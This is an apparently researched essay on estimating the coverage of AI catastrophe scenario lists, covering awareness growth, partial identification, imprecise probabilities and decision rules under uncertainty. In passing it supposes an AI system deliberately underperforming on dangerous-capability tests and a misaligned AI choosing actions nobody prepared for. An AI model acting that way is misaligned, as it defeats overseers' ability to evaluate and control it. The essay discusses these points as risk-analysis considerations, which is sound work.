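The definition of "caused by AI" needs the same care. AIRO's forecast covers catastrophes in which AI is the proximate, or immediate, cause. The earlier list covers any catastrophe to which AI contributes, possibly including a nuclear war that began with bad advice from an AI system. In the expert survey, some forecasters attributed most catastrophic risk to AI because they expected it to be involved in nearly everything, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as largely separate from AI.

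Finally, the scenario study and the forecast should make the same assumptions about the future. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow through 2030 and at 5% if it is rapid. If a study assumes rapid progress and finds a total of 1.5%, its implied coverage is 0.3 (1.5% divided by 5%). Using the unconditional forecast of 2% would wrongly give 0.75.

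### How far to trust the ratio

Ideally, the same people supply both numbers, because otherwise the ratio mixes gaps in the list with differences in how worried the two groups are. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. It divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe. The median ratio was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow. Each figure is, in effect, the coverage of a list of global dangers whose only entry is "AI".

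The total may be wrong even when the definitions match. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these forecasts don't come from a validated model or method, and that people may trust them too much because most published probabilities do come from one. The criticism is limited to forecasts of existential risk. One of the article's writers advises the expert panel.

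AI forecasters have a better record than they did a year ago. In July 2026 one AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. But the test scores forecasts against known outcomes, which don't yet exist for forecasts about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies conditional questions as a particular weakness. When the institute tested AI models on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Coverage is a conditional probability, so asking an AI model for it directly may be less reliable than asking for the two totals.

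Harford sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can check those and may learn something about the larger risks. Until those forecasts have been checked, implied coverage is mainly a test of consistency. A ratio above 1 means at least one of the numbers is wrong, perhaps because the scenarios overlap or because naming them separately inflated their probabilities. A ratio well below 1 could mean that the list has large gaps or that the people who forecast the total were too pessimistic. If those forecasters had the same threats in mind as the people who wrote the list, a ratio close to 1 is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

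### Writing and pricing new scenarios

*Dark Speculation*, a paper by Carpenter and colleagues, divides catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined events and proposes a way to shrink the unimagined group. An organization, such as an insurer or a government agency, writes a detailed story about a possible catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organization updates its estimate of the total risk, publishes it, and begins another round. Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and some imagined events may later be observed.

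The model treats catastrophes of each kind as arriving at random, at a constant average rate, with losses that vary in size. The expected loss per year is the rate (λ) times the average loss (ξ, the Greek letter xi). Leaving aside slow, continuous losses, the "process-knowable risk estimate" adds up the observed and imagined parts:

estimate = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

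Suppose two catastrophes of a known kind have happened in ten years and each cost $3 billion. The observed part is 0.2 × 3, or $0.6 billion a year. The underwriters think that the imagined catastrophes would together happen once in 20 years and cost $40 billion on average, which adds 0.05 × 40, or $2 billion a year. The total estimate is $2.6 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but may notice some of the imagined risks anyway. If that analyst notices a quarter of them, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.25 × 2, or $1.1 billion, which is $1.5 billion too low. In general, the shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where π is the proportion of the imagined risk that the analyst notices. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary.

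A third result is that writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds and when other analysts are slow to notice new dangers on their own. This is plausible, although the paper's formula for how those analysts improve mistakenly subtracts their starting level of awareness from the maximum, so a higher starting value makes them less aware in the first round.

These results measure the ordinary analyst's error against the scenario writers' estimate, not against the true risk. If the underwriters overestimated the imagined catastrophes by a factor of ten, the ordinary analyst's $1.1 billion would be closer to the truth than their $2.6 billion. The model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but people tend to find detailed stories too believable, so the estimates may be too high on average. Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by keeping the writers and underwriters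 separate, so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability.

Under the US terrorism insurance program, the existing model for this arrangement, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose if the attack in a scenario happened. The program therefore provides little experience with the harder task of estimating how often such attacks would happen. Underwriters would also have to estimate rates for whole classes of attacks rather than for single detailed scenarios, and the classes must not overlap.

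The model provides no estimate of the unimagined risk. In the example, that risk could be $0.1 billion a year or $10 billion, and the estimate would still be $2.6 billion. Carpenter and colleagues treat it as "exogenous", meaning its size comes from outside the model. They argue that it doesn't affect their comparison, since neither analyst can detect it. That is correct, but a government deciding how much risk to accept needs the total. Carpenter and colleagues also recognize that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains.

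An analyst could look at how much each round adds. Suppose five rounds add $900 million, $500 million, $300 million, $200 million and $100 million a year. The decline suggests that this team is running out of important scenarios, but it doesn't show that none are left, because a team with a different background might add another $500 million in its first round. The paper's rule for when to stop has the same limitation. An organization following the rule continues as long as another round is worth more than it costs, but that worth depends on what people expect from a scenario nobody has imagined yet.

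Publishing the list could also lower its coverage. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions that people have prepared for and choose one they haven't imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although that makes it harder for groups to combine what they know.

### Taking a new scenario's probability from "other"

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses already under consideration, but it doesn't cover what to do when someone thinks of a new one. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is true if none of the named ones are. This is the same idea as Kaplan and Garrick's "other". The probability given to a new hypothesis is then subtracted from the catch-all's.

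Suppose the four threats have shares of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, with 0.20 for "other". An analyst then thinks of accidental war and adds it to the list with a share of 0.05. "Other" falls to 0.15, coverage rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and the four original shares stay the same.

The catch-all causes more trouble when evidence arrives. Suppose a catastrophe is under way and investigators don't yet know the cause, but they know that military satellites failed first. They think this would happen in 20% of catastrophes caused by any of the four listed threats. To revise the 0.20 on "other", they also need to know how often it would happen in catastrophes with an unlisted cause. The probability of "other" falls to about 6% if that figure is 5%, and rises to 50% if it is 80%. Nobody can defend either figure, because the correct one depends on what the unlisted cause is.

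Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective and want to change Bayesian theory to do without them. But de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the ordinary theory handles new possibilities well. On this view, becoming aware of a possibility means dividing an existing one more finely, so a new threat always comes out of some entry, even if that entry is only "something else".

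### Keeping the old ratios

If the list has no residual category, the probability has to come from the named scenarios. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this. The new possibilities get some probability, and the old ones keep their probabilities relative to one another. For any two old possibilities A and B, with P for the old probabilities and P⁺ for the new ones:

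P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose the analyst treats the four threats as a partition, with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and then adds a fifth scenario with a probability of 0.15. The analyst has to judge the 0.15 separately, because the rule doesn't provide it. If the scenario is outside all four entries, like the accidental war, the analyst multiplies each old weight by 0.85. If it was part of an existing entry, only that entry's weight should fall. For example, the analyst might list attacks on software suppliers separately from other cyberattacks on infrastructure.

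| Threat | Old weight | New scenario outside the four | New scenario split from cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.15 |
| Loss of control | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Seizure of power | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.10 |
| New scenario | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If the old weights were shares of the risk from listed threats, reducing them proportionally does not mean that any threat has become less likely. With starting probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, a share of 0.15 for the new scenario corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%. The total for the listed threats rises from 10% to about 11.8%. The probability of a biological attack remains 4%, but its share of the total falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

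### When the ratios should change

An analyst can't always tell from the old weights which column of the table applies. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) shows this with two examples. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The probabilities for Bob and the landlord should fall equally, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises above 0.5.

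In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and only the lion's should fall.

The two cases look formally identical, since each starts with two possibilities at 0.5 and adds a new one from the same broad category as one of them (tenants or tails). Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, consider a weaker rule that keeps the ratio between two probabilities only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani shows that this rule gives the right answer for the flat but the wrong one for the coin. If Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.2, heads and the lion each fall to 0.4, which gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing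 tails. Mahtani concludes that the right revision depends on attitudes you already had toward possibilities you weren't thinking about, such as how surprised you would be to meet another tenant.

For a threat list, the answer depends on how the analyst arrived at the weight. Suppose the analyst had considered only cyberattacks on the power grid, and the new scenario is an attack through a software supplier. If the 0.30 came from evidence about how often hostile groups attempt destructive cyberattacks of any kind, the case resembles the coin, so the total for cyberattacks stays at 0.30 and the new scenario takes half of it. If the 0.30 came from a study of weaknesses in the grid, the case resembles the flat, so attacks on the grid fall to 0.255 and the total for cyberattacks rises to 0.405. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by keeping a record of what each weight was based on.

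A new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after the partner said they had to work late. An affair seems the obvious explanation until another friend suggests the two might be planning a surprise party. An affair then becomes less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although both were already on the list.

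The same can happen when someone divides an existing possibility. In another of their examples, you don't know whether a cinema's foreign-language film is a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner prefers simple films, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

Something similar could happen with AI threats if an analyst realized that an AI system could deliberately do badly on tests of its dangerous abilities. That possibility adds a route to loss of control, and it also weakens the test evidence that had made other kinds of loss of control seem unlikely. The probability of the whole loss-of-control entry should then rise relative to that of a biological attack by people.

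One could defend the fixed ratios by dividing the change into two steps, first adding the new possibility with the old ratios intact and then revising them in light of what it suggests. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing new is learned between the steps. The division is still useful for record-keeping, since it lets other people see how much of the change came from adding the possibility and how much from a new judgment. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two different stages, first settling how the new possibility fits among the old ones and only then assigning probabilities. An analyst following this order would decide whether an attack on a software supplier was already part of "cyberattack on infrastructure" before changing any numbers.

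Philosophers haven't agreed on a general rule for revising probabilities when a new possibility is identified. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, writes that philosophers have well-developed accounts of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. Analysts can avoid part of the problem by including a residual category from the start. If they later identify a scenario outside the named entries, they can take its probability from that category.

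Analysts also have to decide how large the residual category should be after a scenario is removed from it. Taking the accidental war out of "other" reduced it from 0.20 to 0.15, which is right if the analyst had already allowed for about that much unlisted risk. But if the war was an obvious danger that several experts had missed, the discovery is also evidence that the list was less complete than anyone thought, and "other" might need to go back up to 0.20 or higher. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe and have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are.

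In Good–Turing estimation, discovering a new type of incident can raise the estimated probability of types not yet seen. If the 51st incident in the analyst's records is of a new type, seven types have now occurred once, and the estimate rises from 0.12 to 7/51, or about 0.14. If the incident instead repeats one of the six types that had occurred only once, the estimate falls to 5/51, or about 0.10.

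## Calculating risk and comparing options when coverage is uncertain

Analysts who estimate coverage, for instance from past incidents or forecasts of the total risk, usually get a range. They can still calculate with it, and sometimes every value in the range leads to the same decision. The right formula depends on whether the weights divide catastrophes by the route that leads to them or divide the future into states of the world, in each of which a catastrophe may or may not happen.

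### Two measures against four threats

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures against the four threats in the earlier example. Measure A is a set of controls aimed mainly at biological attacks and cyberattacks. Measure B is a broader one, such as a longer safety review before companies release new AI systems. The list's coverage is 0.7.

| Route | Share of all catastrophes | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
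|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 90% | 50% |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 | 60% | 50% |
| Loss of control | 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 30% | 50% |
| Seizure of power | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0% | 50% |
| Not on the list | 0.30 | 10% | 40% |

If P is the probability of a catastrophe, route i contributes P × κ × wᵢ. A measure that cuts this route by a proportion rᵢ removes P × κ × wᵢ × rᵢ. If it also cuts the unlisted risk by a proportion u, it removes another P × (1 − κ) × u. Adding these up and dividing by P gives the proportion of the total risk that the measure removes:

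reduction = κ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) + (1 − κ) × u

On the listed routes alone, A removes 60% of the risk and B removes 50%. With the unlisted routes included, the ranking reverses:

A: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 45%

B: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 47%

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of both measures, because preventing one catastrophe leaves time for another to happen. If the threats are independent and a measure cuts their combined yearly rate by 45%, a 10% probability of catastrophe falls by about 44%, but a 50% probability falls by only 37%.

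### The point at which the ranking reverses

The government may have little idea what either measure would do to unlisted risks, but it only needs to know the difference between them. A's advantage on the listed routes is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 percentage points. B makes up for this if its effect on unlisted risks is larger than A's by at least 7/0.3, or about 23 points. In general, the reversal point is:

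difference in effect on unlisted risks = κ / (1 − κ) × difference in effect on listed risks

If coverage is 0.5, B needs an advantage of only 10 points on the unlisted risks, but this rises to 90 points at 0.9 coverage, which is barely possible. Above about 0.91, B can't be the better option unless A makes the unlisted risks worse.

A could increase the unlisted risk, which would make u negative. Targeted controls might lead attackers to switch to a method that isn't on the list, or A might include an automated attack-warning system whose false alarms make an accidental war more likely. If A raises the unlisted risk by half, its total reduction falls to 0.42 − 0.15, or 27%. If A raises it by 140%, the total reduction is zero. A measure can't remove more than 100% of the unlisted risk, but it could multiply a small one many times over, so analysts should assess harmful side effects separately.

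### Treating the unlisted part as missing data

Suppose the government is sure that neither measure makes the unlisted risks worse, but knows nothing else about how the measures affect those risks. Then A removes between 42% and 72% of the total risk, and B removes between 35% and 65%. Both ranges are 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the risk is unlisted.

Pollsters have the same problem when people don't answer. If 70% of a sample responds and 60% of those people say yes, the proportion for the whole sample is between 42% and 72%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives this kind of bound and calls the general approach partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. Researchers often get a single value by assuming that data are "missing at random", so that people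 who didn't answer resemble those who did. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal experiments. An analyst who reports that A removes 60% of all catastrophic risk is likewise assuming that threats nobody has described resemble the described ones.

The usual objection to such bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero, so they don't show whether the treatment helps or harms. The bounds here also include zero, since the difference between the measures could be anything from 37 points in A's favor to 23 points in B's.

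A modest assumption can narrow the range. If the government accepts that the broader measure does at least as much as A against unlisted threats, A's largest possible advantage falls from 37 points to 7. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." It helps to show the result without the assumption first, so readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

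### When the scenarios are states of the world

Suppose an analyst lists three ways AI development could go: private companies lead it, governments take it over, or a treaty limits it. Assuming that one of the three happens, the analyst gives them weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The probabilities of catastrophe in these scenarios are 6%, 7% and 1%, so the weighted average is 5%.

The analyst also thinks there is a 20% chance that the future will fit none of these descriptions. Let q be the probability of a listed state, in this case 0.8. By the law of total probability:

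total risk = q × (average risk in listed states) + (1 − q) × (risk in unlisted states)

Suppose the listed states have a total probability of 0.8 and an average risk of 5%. They contribute 0.8 × 5%, or 4 percentage points, to the total risk. The unlisted states have the remaining probability of 0.2, so if their average risk is between 0 and 50%, they add 0 to 10 points, and the total is between 4% and 14%. An analyst who can't defend the 50% limit has to allow for 100%, which raises the maximum total to 24%.

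Quoting the 5% by itself assumes that unlisted states are, on average, as dangerous as listed ones. Like the mean of an incomplete logic tree, the 5% isn't a lower bound, since the total could be 4% if unlisted states carry no risk. If the government's limit is 10%, the total exceeds it only when the risk in unlisted states exceeds 30%, so the useful question is whether that risk could be so high.

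The probability of the listed states can differ greatly from their share of the risk. When the total risk is 14%, the listed states have a probability of 0.8 but account for only 4/14, or 29%, of the risk. Using q in place of κ to compare measures A and B would therefore be a mistake.

A second team might divide the future differently and find a total between 8% and 30%. If both teams are right and mean the same catastrophe, the total must lie in both ranges, so it is between 8% and 14%. Manski gives a medical example in which three ranges for a survival probability (0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1) overlap only between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest, but the other two give the same result without it. If two ranges don't overlap, at least one team has made a mistake or their definitions differ.

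### Bounds for overlapping threats

The calculations so far require mutually exclusive routes or states. If threats overlap and nobody knows by how much, analysts can still put limits on the probability that at least one happens:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 1 if the sum is higher

The lower limit applies when the less likely threats occur only together with the most likely one. The upper limit applies when no two threats occur together. For four threats with probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the probability that at least one occurs is between 4% and 10%. If the threats are independent, it is 9.7%, close to the top of the range. The bounds are much less informative for long lists of probable events. For the 24 overlapping risks in the MIT study, the range is 21.5% to 100%.

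Adding an unlisted threat with an unknown probability of at most 5% would raise the upper limit for the four threats from 10% to 15%. The lower limit would stay at 4% unless someone could show that the unlisted threat was probably separate from the others.

The probability that two events both happen has similar limits. It is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, and at least their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. In the earlier break-in example, the hacker had a 0.5 chance of stealing a password and a 0.4 chance of finding remote access switched on, so the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Assuming independence gave 0.20, and allowing for careless companies gave 0.29.

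*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends these limits to whole risk models. The analyst needs only an upper and a lower curve that enclose each uncertain input's unknown probability distribution. A computer cuts each input's probability into slices and finds the model's lowest and highest result for every combination of slices. It then searches through all the ways of distributing probability over those combinations that are consistent with the individual inputs. In Iskandar's worked example, ignoring or simplifying the dependence between inputs made the range of plausible results too narrow.

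Possibility theory has a similar-looking rule that can mislead here. Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, suggests telling people how possible an event is, where possibility is an upper limit on probability. In this theory, the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, not their sum. If an analyst treated experts' separate upper limits of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% for four scenarios as possibilities, the combined probability could not exceed 4%, although the experts' answers allow for 10%.

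### Sets of probabilities

An analyst who puts coverage between 0.6 and 0.95 is using an imprecise probability, which is a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. The lowest and highest probabilities that members assign to an event are its lower and upper probabilities.

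The standard motivation for using sets of probabilities is an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability explains both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. A set of probabilities in which red has 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3 can explain both, if people prefer bets with known odds.

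The whole set of probability distributions contains more information than a separate range for each event. With coverage between 0.6 and 0.95, the probability that a catastrophe is a biological attack is between 0.24 and 0.38, and the probability that it is unlisted is between 0.05 and 0.40. These probabilities can't both be at the top of their ranges, because lower coverage reduces the probability of every listed event and raises the probability of an unlisted one.

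An analyst who starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of an unlisted state can't learn from inconclusive evidence. Suppose the range is instead 0.1 to 0.5, and the analyst sees evidence four times as likely in an unlisted state as in a listed one. By Bayes' theorem, the new range is 0.31 to 0.80. The same evidence would leave a range of 0 to 1 unchanged, as would any other inconclusive evidence. An analyst who hopes to learn from incidents therefore has to rule out extreme probabilities at the start.

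Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. In an example from Roger White, someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other. They put whichever is true on the heads side, then paint over the heads and tails markings. The coin lands with the statement facing up. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. Now the coin shows heads only if the statement is true, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Critics consider this absurd because you seem to have learned nothing relevant. Defenders reply that people with different precise opinions about the statement would also end up disagreeing about the coin, and none of them would be unreasonable.

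### Belief functions and unassigned mass

Dempster–Shafer theory is a way of recording evidence that points to a group of possibilities without favoring any one of them. The analyst divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. The belief in an event is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. Belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities the event could have, given the masses (Denœux, 2018, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*).

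Suppose an analyst studies 100 near-disasters that seem a fair guide to real catastrophes. Seventy fit the four listed threats, in proportion to their weights. How the analyst should treat the other 30 depends on why they are left over.

If the causes of the 30 remain unknown, any of them could have been a biological attack, so their mass of 0.30 belongs to the set of all possibilities. *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) describes mass on this set as unassigned belief. If investigators have instead found the causes and none fits the list, the 0.30 belongs only to the residual category.

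| Event, given a catastrophe | Causes of the 30 unknown | Causes known to be unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0.21 to 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Loss of control | 0.14 to 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Seizure of power | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Not on the list | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coverage | 0.70 to 1 | 0.70 |

The distinction affects the choice between the two measures. If the 30 cases are unlisted, A removes 45% of the risk and B removes 47%, as before. If their causes are unknown, all 30 might be seizures of power, none of which A stops, or all 30 might be biological attacks, 90% of which it stops. A then removes between 42% and 69% of the risk, and B removes between 47% and 50%. Readers can't do either calculation if a writer calls the 0.30 "uncertain" without saying which kind of uncertainty they mean.

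Philippe Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, lets an analyst put mass in a third place, the empty set, which contains none of the listed possibilities. This mass can represent possibilities that the analyst hasn't conceived of, but in Smets's model it also measures conflict between pieces of evidence. If one reliable witness says that an attack was biological and another says that it was not, all of the mass moves to the empty set, even though the list is complete. A reader who saw a mass of 0.30 on the empty set couldn't tell whether the list was incomplete or the sources disagreed.

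*The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (Wilson, 2013) argues that incomplete lists don't need this device, because a residual category makes them exhaustive. A residual category seems the better choice for threat lists, since it separates missing scenarios from contradictory evidence.

All of these methods still require the analyst to defend some limits. Kutej and Rass (2026) drew on about 370 publications for their review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, and found that ordinary probabilistic methods are still the most common in risk management. They treat "ignorance" as a separate category, in which people can't specify even a plausible range. Saying that unlisted states carry a risk of at most 50% is still a strong claim about states that nobody has described, even though a range can look more modest than a single number.

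### Choosing between the measures

Suppose the total risk is known, coverage is between 0.60 and 0.95, and measure A cuts unlisted risks by 10% while measure B cuts them by 40%. The last two columns give each measure's regret, the gap between its result and the best available result at the same coverage.

| Coverage | A | B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 46% | 6 points | 0 |
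| 0.70 | 45% | 47% | 2 points | 0 |
| 0.95 | 57.5% | 49.5% | 0 | 8 points |

The measures are equally good at a coverage of 0.75. If the whole range of coverage were below that, the government could choose B without any further rule. It should compare the measures at the same coverage, because their separate ranges can overlap even when one measure is always better. For example, with coverage between 0.60 and 0.74, A removes 40% to 47% of the risk and B removes 46% to 47.4%, but B removes more at every coverage in that range. Denœux describes a rule based on this idea, called maximality, which rejects an option only if another does better under every probability in the set.

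If the range for coverage includes 0.75, the government needs a way to weigh the two ends. It could assign probabilities to the possible values of coverage and choose the measure with the higher expected reduction. If 0.60 and 0.95 are equally likely, average coverage is 0.775, and the expected reduction is 48.8% for A and 47.8% for B. The main objection is that these probabilities may have no more support than a single guess at coverage. The result of equal weighting also depends on which values someone includes. Adding 0.65 as a third value lowers the average to 0.733, which gives B the higher expected reduction. Denœux gives an extreme example in which an investor using equal weights changes stocks after splitting one economic scenario into two, one with life on Mars and one without.

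The average also depends on what the analyst holds constant. Suppose the analyst is confident that the four listed threats add up to 10% and is unsure only about the rest. The unlisted risk is then 6.7% if coverage is 0.60 and 0.5% if it is 0.95, for an average of 3.6%. A removes 6 percentage points of listed risk and a tenth of the unlisted risk, or 6.36 points in total. B removes 5 points and 40% of the unlisted risk, or 6.44 points, so B is now slightly better. Low coverage matters more in this calculation because it means a higher total risk, an effect that averaging the percentage reductions would leave out.

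Using maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case, which requires no probabilities. Here that is B, which removes at least 46% of the risk, compared with 40% for A. But because only the worst case counts, maximin would still favor B if coverage were between 0.74 and 1, gaining 0.4 percentage points at the bottom of the range and giving up 10 at the top. Maximin can also go wrong when people make decisions one at a time. In a problem made famous by the philosopher Adam Elga, you can take two bets on a coin whose bias you don't know. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second has the same payoffs with heads and tails swapped. Someone who applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga presented such cases as an objection to imprecise probabilities in general, but later acknowledged that some decision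 rules avoid the problem. A government that reviews safety measures separately could similarly reject two measures that each do harm in different circumstances but do good together.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is A, with a maximum of 6 points compared with 8 for B. This rule takes account of what the government would give up at both ends of the range, but adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the government also considers a measure C that cuts listed risks by 30% and unlisted risks by 80%. C removes 50% of the risk if coverage is 0.60 and 32.5% if it is 0.95. A's largest regret rises to 10 points because C removes the most risk at 0.60 coverage. B's stays at 8 and C's is 25, so the rule now selects B.

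These disagreements are common. In another of Denœux's examples, an investor compares four stocks using five rules, and each stock comes first under at least one of them. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) similarly concludes that the optimal choice depends on the rule used. The government should therefore settle on a rule before it sees which measure ranks first. Otherwise, officials can pick whichever rule supports the measure they already prefer.

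Sometimes the government can choose a mix of both options. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) considers two medical treatments when outcome data are missing, and shows that if neither is certain to be better, the minimax-regret choice is to give each treatment to some of the patients. If the effects of A and B are proportional to spending, the government could put 57% of the budget into A and 43% into B. Its largest regret would then be 3.4 points, compared with 6 points for A alone. Splitting works for funding but not for a law that parliament either passes or rejects.

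*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how this kind of hedging changes as ambiguity grows when a policymaker's experimental evidence may not apply to the people the policy will affect. Under minimax regret, the policymaker follows the experiment when the possible mismatch is small compared with the sampling error. When the mismatch could be larger, the policymaker partly randomizes, and when it could be very large, the policymaker makes the same choice as with no data.

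## Reporting weights together with their coverage

In the earlier choice between two safety measures, the better option depended on whether the list's coverage was above or below 75%. Readers can compare coverage with that threshold only if the analyst publishes a range for it along with the weights. If a report omits the range, many readers will assume that the list is complete, much as climate modelers assumed equal weights for emissions scenarios published without any.

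### What readers need to know

Readers need seven pieces of information to use a set of weights. The table shows how an analyst might supply them for the four threats. The interviews and the expert panel are invented.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and period | A catastrophe to which AI contributes, above an agreed threshold of damage, within ten years |
| What the weights assume | The catastrophe happens through one of the four listed threats |
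| How the analyst chose the threats | Specialists mentioned them most often in 20 interviews |
| Exclusions and reasons | Accidental war, because the analyst had no model of it; job losses, because they don't meet the definition of a catastrophe |
| Overlaps | Only the first catastrophe counts, and it is a loss of control if the AI system was acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it |
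| Coverage and its basis | 50% to 85%, the lowest and highest answers from eight experts |
| Effect on conclusions | Measure A removes more risk if coverage is above 75%, and measure B removes more if it is below |

Leaving out accidental war lowers the list's coverage because such a war could be a catastrophe, but leaving out job losses doesn't, because they are outside the definition of the outcome. If a report only lists "topics not considered", readers can't tell which exclusions lower coverage.

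The basis for the coverage range matters. The eight experts' lowest and highest answers show how much they disagree, but the true value could lie outside that range because all eight could have missed the same threat.

Published studies often give some of this information. MIT, for example, gives the outcome, period and assumed policies for its 24 risks, but not their coverage.

A report should also explain where each scenario ends. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios usually focus on one area, such as cyberattacks, and often don't follow the whole path from the source of danger to the harm. If a scenario ends when a terrorist obtains instructions for a weapon, its probability is not the probability of a deadly attack.

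### Rewriting "40% of AI risk"

Suppose the analyst's summary contains the sentence "Biological attack makes up 40% of AI risk." It gives no outcome or period, and it treats four threats as the whole of AI risk. A better version would be:

> We studied catastrophes to which AI contributes within the next ten years. If one happens through any of our four listed routes, we think there is a 40% chance it will be a biological attack. We estimate that these routes account for 50% to 85% of the total risk, so biological attack accounts for 20% to 34% of it.

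The last two figures are 0.50 × 0.40 and 0.85 × 0.40. A headline with room for only one result should give "20% to 34%", because most readers will take any percentage as a share of the whole risk.

That range reflects only uncertainty about coverage. If the analyst also thinks the 40% could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the share of all risk is between 15% and about 43%. The report should state which uncertainties each range includes.

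The rewritten statement also holds only if "biological attack" means all such attacks. If the analyst studied only attacks with engineered viruses, other biological attacks are in the unlisted part. With coverage of 50%, the share for all biological attacks could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

Neither version gives the total probability of a catastrophe. If that probability is 12.5% in a separate forecast with the same definitions, the probability of a biological catastrophe is between 2.5% and about 4.3%.

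### Drawing the unlisted part

A pie chart in which the four threats fill the whole circle would repeat the original mistake. The analyst could instead draw one bar for each end of the coverage range. In this version, each character stands for about 5% of the total risk:

```
Coverage 50%   BBBBCCCLLS??????????
Coverage 85%   BBBBBBBCCCCCLLLSS???

B  biological attack      C  cyberattack on infrastructure
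L  loss of control        S  seizure of power
?  not on the list
```

At 50% coverage, unlisted scenarios have a larger share of the probability than any of the four listed threats. At 85% coverage, their share is smaller than those of three of the four threats. It is larger than the share for biological attacks whenever coverage is below about 71%.

A single bar at the midpoint would show an unlisted share of 32.5%, a figure that none of the experts gave. In a printed chart, the analyst can make the unlisted part gray or hatched to distinguish it from the studied threats. Dividing the unlisted part into guessed categories would suggest knowledge that the analyst doesn't have.

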